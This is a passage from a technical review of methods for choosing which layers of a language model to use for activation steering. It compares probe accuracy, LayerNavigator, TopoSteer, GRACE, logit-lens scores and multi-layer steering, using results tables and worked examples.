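| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 |

The 26-fold difference is the effect of steering at four layers (0.549) divided by the effect of steering at one (0.021). Moving a single vector from layer 27 to layer 18 added 0.13 to the effect, and steering at three more layers added another 0.40, so about three quarters of the difference came from the extra layers. Wang and colleagues argue that position matters more than the number of layers, because moving the vector multiplied the effect by seven. But the interval for layer 27 includes zero, which makes any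 ratio to that layer's effect unstable. If the true effect there were 0.05, the 26 would fall to 11. The interval for layer 18 also just includes zero, and the two single-layer intervals overlap widely.

Their sweep of single layers is better evidence, since it used 100 generations for each combination of layer, emotion and strength. Steering raised joy by 0.194 at layer 18 and hardly at all at layers 25 to 27, so this model's last layers do seem to be a bad place to steer. But the evidence is mostly about joy. The largest single-layer effects were 0.079 for anger and 0.040 for sadness, and when GPT-5.5 judged text steered at four layers, both emotions increased by only about 0.02.

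Layer 27 is also the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, with only the output map after it. Probe accuracy peaked there by only a small margin, having already reached 95% of its peak by layer 20, the best layer for steering. A rule that took the earliest layer within 5% of the peak would have chosen layer 20. The failure in this model came largely from choosing the highest point on a nearly flat accuracy curve.

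### Readability times later influence

Wang and colleagues propose that a layer steers well if the concept is readable there and enough layers remain to act on it. As a formula,

steering effect at layer l ∝ max(0, a_l − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

where a_l is the probe's accuracy, L is the index of the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds. Take a model whose last layer is 27, with θ = 0.5 and τ = 0. If accuracy is 0.60 at layer 15, 0.70 at layer 20 and 0.72 at layer 25, the products are 1.2, 1.4 and 0.44. The formula picks layer 20, although the probe is slightly more accurate at layer 25.

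They support the idea with a logit lens analysis of Qwen2.5-Omni. The word for the target emotion typically entered the model's top 50 next-token candidates at layer 23, shortly after the layer where steering was most effective. They interpret this to mean that steering works once the representation is stable but before the model has settled on particular words.

The formula gave layer 20 for Qwen2.5-Omni, which matched the measured peak, and layer 16 for Phi-4, where the measured peak was layer 15. These are weak tests, because Wang and colleagues chose θ and τ separately for each model to match the peak they were predicting. The fitted values also differ a lot between models (τ = 0 for Qwen and τ = 14 for Phi-4), so it isn't obvious which values to use for a new model.

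For MiniCPM, the formula predicted that steering would peak at layer 10, but the measured peak was layer 19. No choice of thresholds could have reduced this nine-layer error, because the formula can never put the steering peak later than the probe peak. After the probe's best layer, accuracy is no higher and fewer layers remain, so the formula's product can't increase. Wang and colleagues suggest that the formula lacks a third factor, a model-specific depth that a representation must reach before steering can work.

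A simpler explanation may be that the measured peak is unreliable. Steering MiniCPM towards joy at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 produced an increase of only 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122. If steering hardly works in a model, the position of its best layer could easily be noise. That would explain the formula's error, but it would leave only two models to support the claim that steering peaks fall in the same range.

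### Cases where probe accuracy works better

The best evidence for steering at the layer where a probe works best comes from Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*. They steer reasoning models towards steps that make progress on a problem. They had GPT-5.6 label candidate steps, then trained a probe at every tenth of the model's depth to separate useful steps from unproductive ones. The probe's AUROC was highest at about 70%, 60%, 70% and 80% depth in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters respectively. Steering at those depths also solved the most problems within four attempts, averaged over nine benchmarks.

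The match between the best probing and steering depths in all four models is unlikely to be luck. If the steering peak were equally likely to fall at any of the five tested depths from 50% to 90%, regardless of the probe, all four would match about once in 625 times. But the depths match only to the nearest tenth, which is three or four layers in these models, and all four models belong to one family.

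The method may favour layers that are easy to read. Before each intervention, it picks a steering vector by comparing the model's current state at the chosen layer with stored states. Removing this matching step hurt performance more than removing any other component. A layer with clearer representations could therefore help by improving the choice of vector, which would not happen in ordinary steering that uses the same vector every time.

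The evidence from speech recognition is more mixed. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) steered the audio encoders of three systems to try to reduce errors for groups of speakers whose speech the systems transcribe badly. For example, at each layer they moved the activations of teenage speakers towards those of speakers in their forties. They computed the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the largest reduction in errors from steering at that layer.

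| System, attribute and recordings | Direction | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex/gender, Common Voice | probe weights | −0.29 | 0.16 |
| Whisper, sex/gender, Common Voice | difference of means | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| HuBERT, age, Speech Accent Archive | probe weights | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| HuBERT, age, Common Voice | difference of means | 0.64 | 0.001 |

For age in HuBERT on Common Voice, the best layer was 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. For sex/gender in Whisper, with the difference of means, it was 9 for the probe and 23 for steering. Some of the low correlations may reflect noise, because steering never reduced a group's error rate by as much as one percentage point in the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues reran. The goal of reducing a group's error rate also differs from that of ordinary steering. A speaker's sex can be easy to read from an encoder without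 being the reason the system gets words wrong, in which case steering at any layer would not help much.

### When the change does not last

Steering at a layer with an accurate probe can also fail because later layers undo the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 because the probes for all its domains were close to their best there, but adding the probe weights at a single layer didn't change the model's behaviour. Probes could detect the shift just after the steered layer, but not a few layers later. Steering a range of layers made the shift last to the output.

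Bourrel and colleagues found the same in Wav2Vec2, another speech system. After they steered male speakers towards female ones at layer 4, a probe at the next layer classified 99.87% of the recordings as female, up from 8.09%. By the last layer, the share classified as female differed by less than one percentage point with and without steering, and the error rate had risen slightly.

Running probes on the layers after an intervention is a useful check that doesn't require generating text. If the probes no longer detect the shift at the last layer, the intervention layer or the vector is probably a poor choice. But a lasting shift doesn't guarantee a useful effect. After a similar intervention in Whisper, the probe still classified 96.53% of recordings as female at the last layer, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 points.

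### Using a probe sweep to narrow the search

A probe sweep is most useful for finding where a concept becomes readable. If the two classes barely separate at a layer, the difference of means there is mostly noise and is unlikely to steer well. Adding a vector built at another layer may still work there, since Panickssery and colleagues' layer-13 vector also worked at other layers.

The layer where probe accuracy first plateaus is usually a better guide to the best steering layer than the layer where accuracy peaks. The two coincided in Qwen2.5-Omni, and for deception in Llama-3.1-8B the plateau and the steering block both begin at layer 11. In Llama 2 7B, refusal became separable only a few layers before the best steering layer. High stakes and sycophancy may be exceptions, so some layers well before the plateau are also worth testing.

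Testing a few candidates also protects against a bad first choice. *Sweep Less, Steer More* ranked layers by how well the two classes separate along the steering direction, a measure closely related to probe accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the top-ranked layer gave a median of 83% of the improvement from the best layer in a full sweep. Choosing the best of the top three on validation data raised this to 97%. The sweep started at layer 10, which excluded some layers where the ranking could have been badly wrong.

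Probe accuracy is a worse guide to where to steer when the probe and the intervention target different tokens or attributes. For example, the probe may read the end of a reply while the steering vector acts on the prompt, or it may detect an attribute that has little to do with the behaviour the researcher wants to change. High accuracy in the last few layers is also a poor reason to steer there.

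Steering can work at a layer even when an attempt to read the concept there fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that function vectors could make models perform tasks even when the logit lens didn't reveal the relevant information in the residual stream. A trained probe might have found that information, but a researcher who used the lens to rule out layers could have discarded some that worked.

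## Scores that predict a good layer without steering

Anyone who builds a difference-of-means vector already has the activations of every contrastive pair at every layer. A selection score reduces these to one number per layer, meant to predict where steering will work. Probe accuracy, one such score, often picks a poor layer for steering. More recent scores are intended to measure something closer to what steering uses. If one of them worked well, a few minutes of arithmetic could replace a sweep of a hundred or more steered runs.

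Most of these scores start from the displacement of a pair, which is the difference between its two activations at layer l:

δ_i = h_l(x_i⁺) − h_l(x_i⁻)

The steering vector v_l is the average of the N displacements. The scores differ in which property of the displacements they reward.

### Separation plus consistency

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, add two terms:

S_l = D_l + C_l

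D_l measures how well the two classes separate along the steering vector. Project all activations onto v_l, and let B be the variance between the class averages and W the variance within the classes. Then

D_l = B / (B + W)

which is close to 1 when the classes barely overlap. C_l measures how consistently the pairs point in the same direction. It is the average cosine between each displacement and the steering vector:

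C_l = (1/N) Σ cos(δ_i, v_l)

The idea is that at a good layer, the behaviour is clearly distinguishable and one average vector suits most examples. The score needs no new data and almost no computation. Sun and colleagues designed it mainly for choosing several layers at once, when there are too many possible combinations to test them all. They report better results than existing selection strategies.

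The separation term is closely related to d′, the score that *Sweep Less, Steer More* uses to rank layers. d′ is the distance between the class averages along the steering vector, divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. For classes of equal size,

D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

so the two rank layers in the same order if they use the same activations. However, D flattens out as separation grows. Raising d′ from 5 to 10 raises D only from 0.86 to 0.96, so among well-separated layers the consistency term mostly decides LayerNavigator's ranking.

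Separation may help because it makes the estimated direction of a feature more accurate. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) built synthetic data in which they knew a feature's true direction, and found that separation correlated strongly with how closely the estimated direction matched it. They also found that simple separation measures predicted how well steering worked in real models, even after controlling for layer and dataset. Still, among several layers with good separation, the one with the greatest separation may not be the best.

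For free generation, how well d′ predicts a good layer depends on which tokens the activations come from. *Sweep Less, Steer More* tried three choices of tokens for five behaviours in three models. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that the top-ranked layers achieved.

| Activations used for the vector and the score | Top-ranked layer | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
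| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Vectors from the last response token, for which the score was least reliable, also steered worst overall. With better token positions, the score still sometimes picked a layer much worse than the best one. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, with activations from the last prompt token, steering at the top-ranked layer scored 0.44, compared with 0.97 at the best layer. Testing three layers instead of one recovered most such losses, though in this case it only raised the result to 0.60. Testing three layers takes 15 steered runs, compared with 110 for the full sweep, so d′ is more useful for shortening a sweep than for replacing it.

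In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) use a simpler rule. They steer every layer where the projections of the two class averages onto a shared feature direction have opposite signs.

### The length of a tree

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, argue that LayerNavigator overlooks how spread out the displacements are. They treat each displacement as a point and connect all the points with a minimum spanning tree, the set of straight lines with the smallest total length that links every point to the rest. The score is that total length:

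s_l = Σ w(e)

where w(e) is the length of line e. They pick the layer with the longest tree.

Before measuring, they rescale every coordinate at each layer to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because otherwise the growth of the residual stream could determine the ranking. They use the rescaled activations only for the score and steer with the ordinary difference of means. Computing all the distances takes on the order of N²d operations per layer, or about 2 billion with 700 pairs and d = 4,096, which is very little compared with running the model.

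A toy case with two layers, three pairs and two dimensions shows how this score differs from consistency. It leaves out the rescaling.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Displacements | (2, 0), (2, 0.2), (2, −0.2) | (1, 0), (3, 0.5), (5, −0.5) |
| Steering vector | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Consistency C | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Tree length | 0.4 | 4.3 |

In layer A, the tree has two lines of length 0.2. In layer B, the lines have lengths √4.25 ≈ 2.06 and √5 ≈ 2.24. Within each layer, all the displacements point in nearly the same direction, so consistency barely distinguishes the two layers. But in layer B one pair moves five times as far as another, which makes the tree more than ten times as long as in layer A, so TopoSteer would choose layer B.

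The tree's length doesn't depend on the average displacement, which is odd for a method of choosing where to steer, because the average displacement is the steering vector. Adding (10, 0) to every displacement in layer A would make the steering vector six times as long but leave the tree's length at 0.4. With the rescaling, greater separation between the classes even shortens the tree, because each coordinate is divided by a standard deviation that grows with the separation.

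Nguyen and colleagues prove that their score and D can rank layers in opposite orders. Keep the class averages fixed and multiply all variation within the classes by σ, without rescaling again. The tree becomes σ times as long, while D becomes

B / (B + σ²W)

If B = W, doubling the variation doubles the tree length and lowers D from 0.5 to 0.2. The theorem shows that the scores measure different things, but it gives no reason to think that a longer tree means better steering. One might expect it to mean worse steering, because an average describes individual examples less well when they vary more.

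A few outliers can also lengthen a tree, so the method reports the longest line's share of the total length. A large share means the score may depend on a single gap between groups of points.

### Agreement at the last prompt token

GRACE, the method in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, rewards displacements that agree in direction. Its score is the average cosine over all pairs of displacements:

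A_l = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} cos(δ_i, δ_j)

In the toy case, GRACE's score is 0.990 for layer A and 0.982 for layer B, which puts layer A slightly ahead. The score, A, is closely related to LayerNavigator's consistency term, C. When there are many displacements of similar length, A is approximately C², so the two rank layers in nearly the same order.

However, the displacements that GRACE scores are related to the ones that make up the steering vector, but not the same. GRACE measures agreement at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions, which gives 500 displacements per layer. The steering vector comes from activations averaged over the responses, because vectors made this way steered better.

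GRACE uses the score to narrow the search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement, then looks for the best combination of layer and coefficient. An optimiser runs up to 50 trials, choosing each new setting based on the results so far. The coefficient can take nine values from 0.5 to 4.5. On Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, keeping only 15 reduces the possible settings from 558 to 135.

On average over three model families, the restricted search needed 39.8% fewer trials than a search over all layers to reach 95% of its own best result. This is a useful saving, but the agreement score may not account for all of it. Leaving out the first and last few layers by hand might also save many trials. And because each search is measured against its own best result, a search that missed the best layer would have a lower target and could reach it sooner. This effect is probably small, since the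 best results stayed largely the same with the restriction.

### Why agreement and spread might both predict success

GRACE scores layers higher when the displacements agree, while TopoSteer scores them higher when the displacements spread out. These criteria don't directly conflict in TopoSteer's main version, because displacements can point the same way and still have very different lengths, as in layer B.

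A second version of TopoSteer does conflict with GRACE. It scales every displacement to length 1 before building the tree, so only directions count. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos, so the tree gets longer as neighbouring displacements agree less. In the toy case, the tree lengths change to 0.20 and 0.26. This version rewards almost exactly what GRACE penalises, and it has the best average result in TopoSteer's experiments.

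The format of the data may explain part of this. TopoSteer's tests use questions with a Yes or No answer, and record activations after the answer. For about half the questions the behaviour corresponds to Yes and for the other half to No. Nguyen and colleagues note that each displacement therefore has the form

δ_i = ±t + b_i

where t comes from the difference between the two words and b_i from the behaviour. The t parts cancel in the steering vector, but they still affect each cosine. Suppose every b_i has length 1 and points the same way, while t has length 2 and is at right angles to it. Consistency is then only 1/√5, or 0.45, even though all the examples agree perfectly about the behaviour. At the last prompt token there is no answer yet, so GRACE avoids this problem. Agreement could therefore be informative in GRACE's data and misleading in TopoSteer's.

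The two scores may also rule out the same early layers for different reasons. In early layers, the displacement between Yes and No answers probably consists mostly of the difference between those two words. The displacements would then form two tight clusters with a short tree, and spread out only once the model has combined the answer with the question. In GRACE's data, the last prompt token is the same under both instructions, so displacements there can become consistent only after attention has brought in information from the instruction. Long trees and high agreement could thus both indicate that the model has processed the contrast. This explanation is speculative, but it could be tested by computing both scores on the same activations and comparing them with the same steered runs.

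The standards for success also differ. GRACE needs only one good layer among 15, while TopoSteer with a budget of one layer has to pick a good layer directly.

### How much better than a random layer?

TopoSteer's main experiment is useful because it includes a randomly chosen layer. It covers six personality and goal traits, such as conscientiousness, in five models, with 100 test questions per task and a fixed steering coefficient of 1. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that matches the trait when steering at one layer.

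| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Separation only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer (main) | TopoSteer (unit length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
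| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

On average, steering at the layer picked by TopoSteer's main version beats steering at a random layer by about 1.4 percentage points, and LayerNavigator's pick beats it by about 1.1. Steering at a random layer adds only 1.3 points over no steering, so both scores roughly double a small effect. Most of the gain over a random layer comes from the two Llama models. In the two larger Qwen models, all the methods are within a point of no steering, so a good choice of layer had little to improve. A larger steering coefficient might have shown clearer differences between the layers.

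The unit-length version does better, beating a random layer by 2.6 points, but that lead depends heavily on Qwen2.5 3B. Without that model, the lead falls to 1.3 points, slightly less than the main version's.

Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beats LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, which cover five models and budgets of one, two or three layers. That count uses whichever of TopoSteer's two versions did better in each comparison, which someone choosing a layer without test results wouldn't know. The main version alone wins 7 comparisons, ties 1 and loses 7. It averages 78.9 across all 15 and LayerNavigator averages 78.8, so these results give no reason to prefer either method.

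The same study compares the main version of TopoSteer with a selector that learns from steered runs on labelled examples. The selector averages 81.3, which is 2.4 points more than TopoSteer, while TopoSteer beats random selection by only 1.4 points over the same budgets. The selector took 15.9 minutes to run all six tasks, compared with 8.4 for TopoSteer. It also adapts its layers to each input, which may account for some of its advantage. Still, there isn't much reason to avoid testing layers by steering when it takes only a few extra minutes.

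Choosing a layer by separation alone did slightly worse than choosing one at random. This is hard to reconcile with the strong results for d′ in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, since d′ ranks layers in the same order. One explanation is that the d′ study used the best of five coefficients at each layer, so a layer that needed a larger coefficient could still do well. Another is that it compared the top-ranked layer with the best layer, not with a random one. If most layers from 10 to 31 steer well at the right coefficient, a random layer might also recover a large share of the best improvement. The 83% that d′ achieved on multiple-choice questions is therefore hard to interpret without the result for a random layer.

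### Logit-lens accuracy and single-word answers

The *Linear Accessibility Profile*, from Billa, takes a different approach and scores layers with the logit lens. For a set of prompts that each have one correct next token, the score is the share for which the lens already ranks that token first:

A_lin(l) = share of prompts where the top token of W_U LN(h_l) is correct

The score is high where the residual stream is already close to a prediction of the right word. Computing it takes one ordinary run per prompt, plus one multiplication by the output matrix per layer. Billa estimates that the multiplications add about 10% to the compute for the run, and that the method takes about one-thirtieth of the compute needed to steer at every layer of a 32-layer model.

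The reasoning behind it is that a steering vector affects the output partly by passing through the output map itself. If the map were linear, adding d to the state would change the logits by exactly the logits of d:

logits(h + d) ≈ logits(h) + logits(d)

Steering towards "Paris" should work when the vector for Paris gives "Paris" a high logit. This approximation is most reasonable near the end of the model, where few layers remain to transform the vector.

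Billa tested five kinds of completion on Gemma-2-2B, which has layers 0 to 25. Each steering vector pushed the model towards one word, such as "November" for sequences or "9" for arithmetic, on prompts with a different correct answer. At layer 13, the middle layer, steering raised the probability of the target word by at most 0.006. The table gives the increase at the best layer and at the layers that three simple rules would pick. Two entries are missing because the target word had too few prompts.

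| Type of completion | Best layer | Highest lens accuracy, excluding the last layer | Always layer 24 | Most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word transformation | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | n/a |
| Analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | n/a |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The best layers were 22 to 24, at normalised depths of about 0.85 to 0.92, which is a clear counterexample to the rule of steering at the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, lens accuracy also stayed at zero for the first 70–80% of the layers and correlated positively with the steering effect for all completion types tested.

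Probe accuracy would not have shown which layers to steer. A logistic regression probe scored above 93% at every layer of Gemma-2-2B for all five types, including layers where steering had no effect. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, such a probe can find some boundary between almost any two groups. Steering at the layer the probe chose was useless for sequences but recovered most of the effect for arithmetic, so Billa's general claim that steering at that layer does almost nothing is too strong.

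The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The vector for "dark" in the analogy set came from only three prompts with that answer, and the one for "thin" in the word transformation set came from four. Another of Billa's comparisons gives quite different increases at some of the same layers, such as 0.157 instead of 0.350 for sequences at layer 24. The middle layer fails in both comparisons.

### Changing the reasoning or writing the word

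Billa's results mostly fit the explanation that a vector added near the output makes one word more likely, rather than changing something the model reasons about. The arithmetic vector succeeds when it makes the model more likely to answer 9 to a sum such as 2 + 5. By layer 23, the model has probably worked out its answer, so the vector only has to shift probability from that answer to 9.

The steered text looks more impressive, but it doesn't settle the question. When Billa steered OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, another small model, from London to Paris, the model placed Big Ben in the 16th arrondissement of Paris. It could have written this without any deeper change in how it represents Big Ben's location, because it generates one token at a time, and "16th arrondissement" is a natural continuation once "Paris" is in the text.

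*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) proposes a more careful test using function vectors. The test starts from a shuffled prompt and takes the corresponding hidden states from the correct prompt. Its interventions include adding the usual steering vector, adding that vector scaled to match the natural difference between the two prompts, and inserting the state from the correct prompt. A vector that works only when it is much stronger than the natural difference is less likely to reproduce something the model normally computes.

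Matching the natural state is weaker evidence near the output. At layer 24 of 26, the model's own state may be mostly a prediction of the next word, so inserting it would also change the answer without changing the reasoning. A question that requires one more step would be more informative. Suppose a prompt asks which river runs through the capital of England, and a vector pushes London towards Paris. If the model answers "the Seine", the vector has changed an intermediate result that the model then used. If it answers "Paris", the vector has probably just promoted that word. With only two or three layers left, the model would have little chance to look up the river.

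*Sweep Less, Steer More* points out that logit-lens accuracy needs a single correct token, so it can't score layers for behaviours such as sycophancy and hallucination, which don't have one. For refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa instead scored layers by the separability of the refusal direction. Separability and the steering effect were both high at layers 8 to 15 of this 16-layer model, and separability was already 0.988 at the middle layer. This example supports steering at layers where the classes separate, but it gives no reason to steer only near the output.

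Late steering may also explain TopoSteer's best result. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5 3B, with a budget of three layers, the unit-length version chose layers 33 to 35, the last three in the model, and LayerNavigator chose 21 to 23. The probability of the matching answer was 84.9% with the late layers and 51.6% with the earlier ones. The answer is a single word, Yes or No, so steering the late layers may simply have been better at producing that word.

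### Depth and the failure on geography

Logit-lens accuracy and the effect of steering both tend to rise with depth, which alone would make them correlate. Their rank correlation across layers, pooled over the five types of completion, is 0.78. It fell to 0.51 when Billa controlled for layer index, but remained statistically significant for every type except geography.

This control removes only a straight-line trend. Both curves stay near zero for most of the network and then rise sharply, so part of the shared pattern remains after the control. Neighbouring layers also have similar values, so the 130 combinations of layer and completion type are far from independent and the reported p-values are probably too small.

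Another of Billa's measurements shows how easily depth produces a correlation. It records how much a small random push at each layer changes the final logits, so it contains no information about the concept's direction. Yet for sequences, arithmetic and analogies, it correlated more strongly with the steering effect than lens accuracy did. For arithmetic, the rank correlation was −0.99, compared with 0.72 for the lens.

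Always steering at layer 24 gave at least 99% of the best effect for three of the five types, 92% for arithmetic and 79% for geography. The lens did better than this fixed rule only for arithmetic and geography, so most of the benefit in this model came from knowing that single-word answers need a late layer.

If the last layer is included, the score fails completely for geography. Lens accuracy was highest at that layer, layer 25, where steering achieved 0.1% of the best effect. Excluding the last layer leads to the right choice, as in the table above. The exclusion is reasonable because the lens behaves unusually at the last layer in several models, but here it is tested on the same data where the failure was found. New concepts would be a better test of the rule.

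The tuned lens, a more accurate version of the lens, did not solve the problem. It gave the right layer for geography, but the layers it gave for analogies and sequences recovered only 8% and 47% of the best effect, and the layer it gave for arithmetic slightly lowered the probability of the target. The tuned lens detects answers earlier, at layers where adding the vector does not yet produce the word. The uncorrected lens seems to work better because it measures closeness to the output rather than whether the information is present.

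There is better evidence that the Linear Accessibility Profile predicts whether a concept can be steered at all. Billa built 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, and used matching templates and similar numbers of examples. The rank correlation between a set's highest lens accuracy and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Depth can't explain this correlation, because it compares concepts, not layers. Part of it comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among sets with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

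One exception is whether a number is odd or even, where lens accuracy reached 0.27 but steering had almost no effect. When Billa passed the steering vector through the output map, more than 13,000 tokens ranked above the target word "odd". The model could predict the right word from its intermediate state, but the difference between the two classes did not point towards that word.

### What rewording does to the choice

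A useful score should pick about the same layer when the examples mean the same thing but use different words. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested this for LayerNavigator with six traits and five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They changed the questions by swapping in synonyms, altering characters, or replacing words with ones that another language model suggested. They then recomputed the steering vectors and scores and measured the shift

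|l*(original) − l*(reworded)|

where l* is the highest-scoring layer. The chosen layer moved by up to 17 positions. Even in a 48-layer model, that is more than a third of the depth.

The shift of 17 is the largest, not a typical one. The changes came from methods designed to make a model fail while keeping the meaning similar, so ordinary typos and paraphrases may have less effect. A large shift is also harmless if both layers steer equally well.

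Another result from Le and Le suggests that the instability does matter. When they built vectors from the altered questions, difference-of-means steering partly recovered its effect in the medium and large models, but LayerNavigator consistently failed to find the layer where these vectors worked best.

Anyone using a selection score can check whether its top layer is stable by computing the score on several random halves of the contrastive pairs and on a paraphrased copy. This takes little compute and requires no steering. If the top layer moves between distant parts of the network, the score has not identified a single layer, and steered runs at a few of the candidates are the only way to choose between them.

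## Steering one layer, several layers, or a different layer for each input

When several layers steer about equally well, a researcher can steer all of them instead of picking one. The best layer may also vary from prompt to prompt, so another option is to choose layers for each prompt. Both methods often improve steering, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the layers themselves. Steering more layers usually means a larger total push, and a method that picks layers for each prompt may succeed by computing the right answer itself.

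### When a push at one layer fades

The main argument for steering several layers is that later layers can undo a change made at only one. In *Stories in Space*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and, after each sentence, rated from 0 to 10 how well an emotion such as happiness described the story so far. When the researchers steered along a happiness probe's weights at one layer, the effect faded in later layers, but it lasted to the output when they steered layers 7 to 14 together. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model can correct earlier interventions more easily because more computation follows them.

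The failure may have been due as much to the vector as to steering at a single layer. The researchers also steered with differences of means, which worked at one layer. A probe's weights can point away from the direction the model uses, as Marks and Tegmark explained, so the extra layers may have compensated for a poor vector. Steering at eight layers also adds a larger total change than steering at one, unless the coefficients are reduced to match. A different vector and a larger coefficient at the original layer are worth trying before steering more layers.

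### More layers usually mean a larger push

The vectors of neighbouring layers often point in similar directions, so their effects add up. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* found that the effective layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct lie in a middle band and that their vectors have an average cosine of 0.65. Suppose three such vectors each have length 1, and each push passes unchanged through the layers that follow. The total push then has length

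√(3 + 6 × 0.65) ≈ 2.6

so steering three layers with a coefficient of 1 is roughly like steering one layer with 2.6. Dividing each coefficient by √3, which the study also tried, still leaves a total of about 1.5.

Steering several layers can do harm on prompts that needed no steering. For a trait called "desire to create allies", the study ranked layers by their average individual effect and steered the top one, two or three. The average probability of the matching answer was 81.2% without steering, 90.3% with one layer, 89.2% with two and 80.6% with three. Yet on the 44 of 100 prompts where the matching answer had a probability below 99%, steering three layers raised that probability by an average of 39 points. If both results refer to the same three layers, the other 56 prompts must have lost an average of about 32 points. Skipping the prompts the model already answers as intended would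 have helped more here than a better choice of layers.

In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that changing every layer lowered accuracy. They amplified neurons instead of adding vectors, multiplying the 100 neurons most active for a school subject by 1.5 and the next 400 by 1.2 in each layer's MLP in Qwen2.5-3B. The unmodified model scored 31.56% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 14 subjects. Changing all 36 layers lowered the score to 29.41%, while changing only the 21 layers that had individually helped on validation data raised it to 32.92%.

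This is good evidence against steering all 36 layers, but weaker evidence that the right 21 were chosen. If no layer had any real effect, about 18 of the 36 would still look helpful by chance. Steering 21 random layers would show whether it mattered which layers were chosen or only that there were fewer of them. Steering the best single layer gained 1.17 points on validation data, nearly as much as the 1.36 points gained on test data by steering all 21, although the 1.17 is probably inflated because it is the highest of 36 scores. With the same procedure, Qwen3-8B gained only 0.45 points.

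### Recomputing vectors after each change

A steering vector computed on the unsteered model can be wrong for a later layer once an earlier layer is also steered. Suppose a researcher steers layers 10 and 15, and the difference of means between positive and negative examples at layer 15 is 10 units. If steering layer 10 has already shifted the activations at layer 15 by 7 of those units, adding the original vector overshoots by 7. A vector recomputed with layer 10 steered would add only the remaining 3.

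Mean-AcT is a method that does this layer by layer. As Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, describe it, the vector at layer k is

r_k = μ_target(k) − μ_source(k)

where the source examples have already passed through all the earlier steered layers, and the target examples have passed through the unsteered model. Each vector therefore covers only the gap that remains. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues argue that some gap still persists, because the layers keep disturbing the state. They add one term that accumulates the gap over earlier layers and another that limits overshoot. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this brought the remaining part of the initial gap close to zero, while ordinary recomputation left it on a plateau.

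In the TopoSteer experiments, Nguyen and colleagues tested how recomputing the steering vectors and layer scores affects behaviour. In simultaneous steering, they computed all vectors and scores once, on the unsteered model. In sequential steering, they added one layer at a time, running the contrastive pairs through the steered model and recomputing the vectors and scores before choosing the next layer. The table gives the probability, in percent, of the answer that matches the trait, averaged over five models.

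| Selection method | One layer | Two, simultaneous | Two, sequential | Three, simultaneous | Three, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| TopoSteer (main) | 78.0 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| TopoSteer (unit length) | 79.2 | 83.1 | 82.5 | 82.2 | 81.4 |

Recomputation made little difference, and it lowered the average more often than it raised it. With simultaneous steering, adding a second layer helped every method, including random selection, but adding a third helped very little or made results slightly worse. Every steered layer had a coefficient of 1, so the gain from the second layer may just reflect stronger steering overall.

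These results are a weak test of the overshoot argument, because the sequential protocol seems to recompute something different from Mean-AcT. It appears to steer both members of each contrastive pair before taking their difference. If steering shifts both members equally, the shift cancels out, so the new vector would not shrink to reflect the part of the gap already closed. The protocol also picks layers by score, not by depth. If the second layer it picks is earlier in the model than the first, the activations there haven't changed and the vector stays the same.

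### Choosing a layer for each prompt

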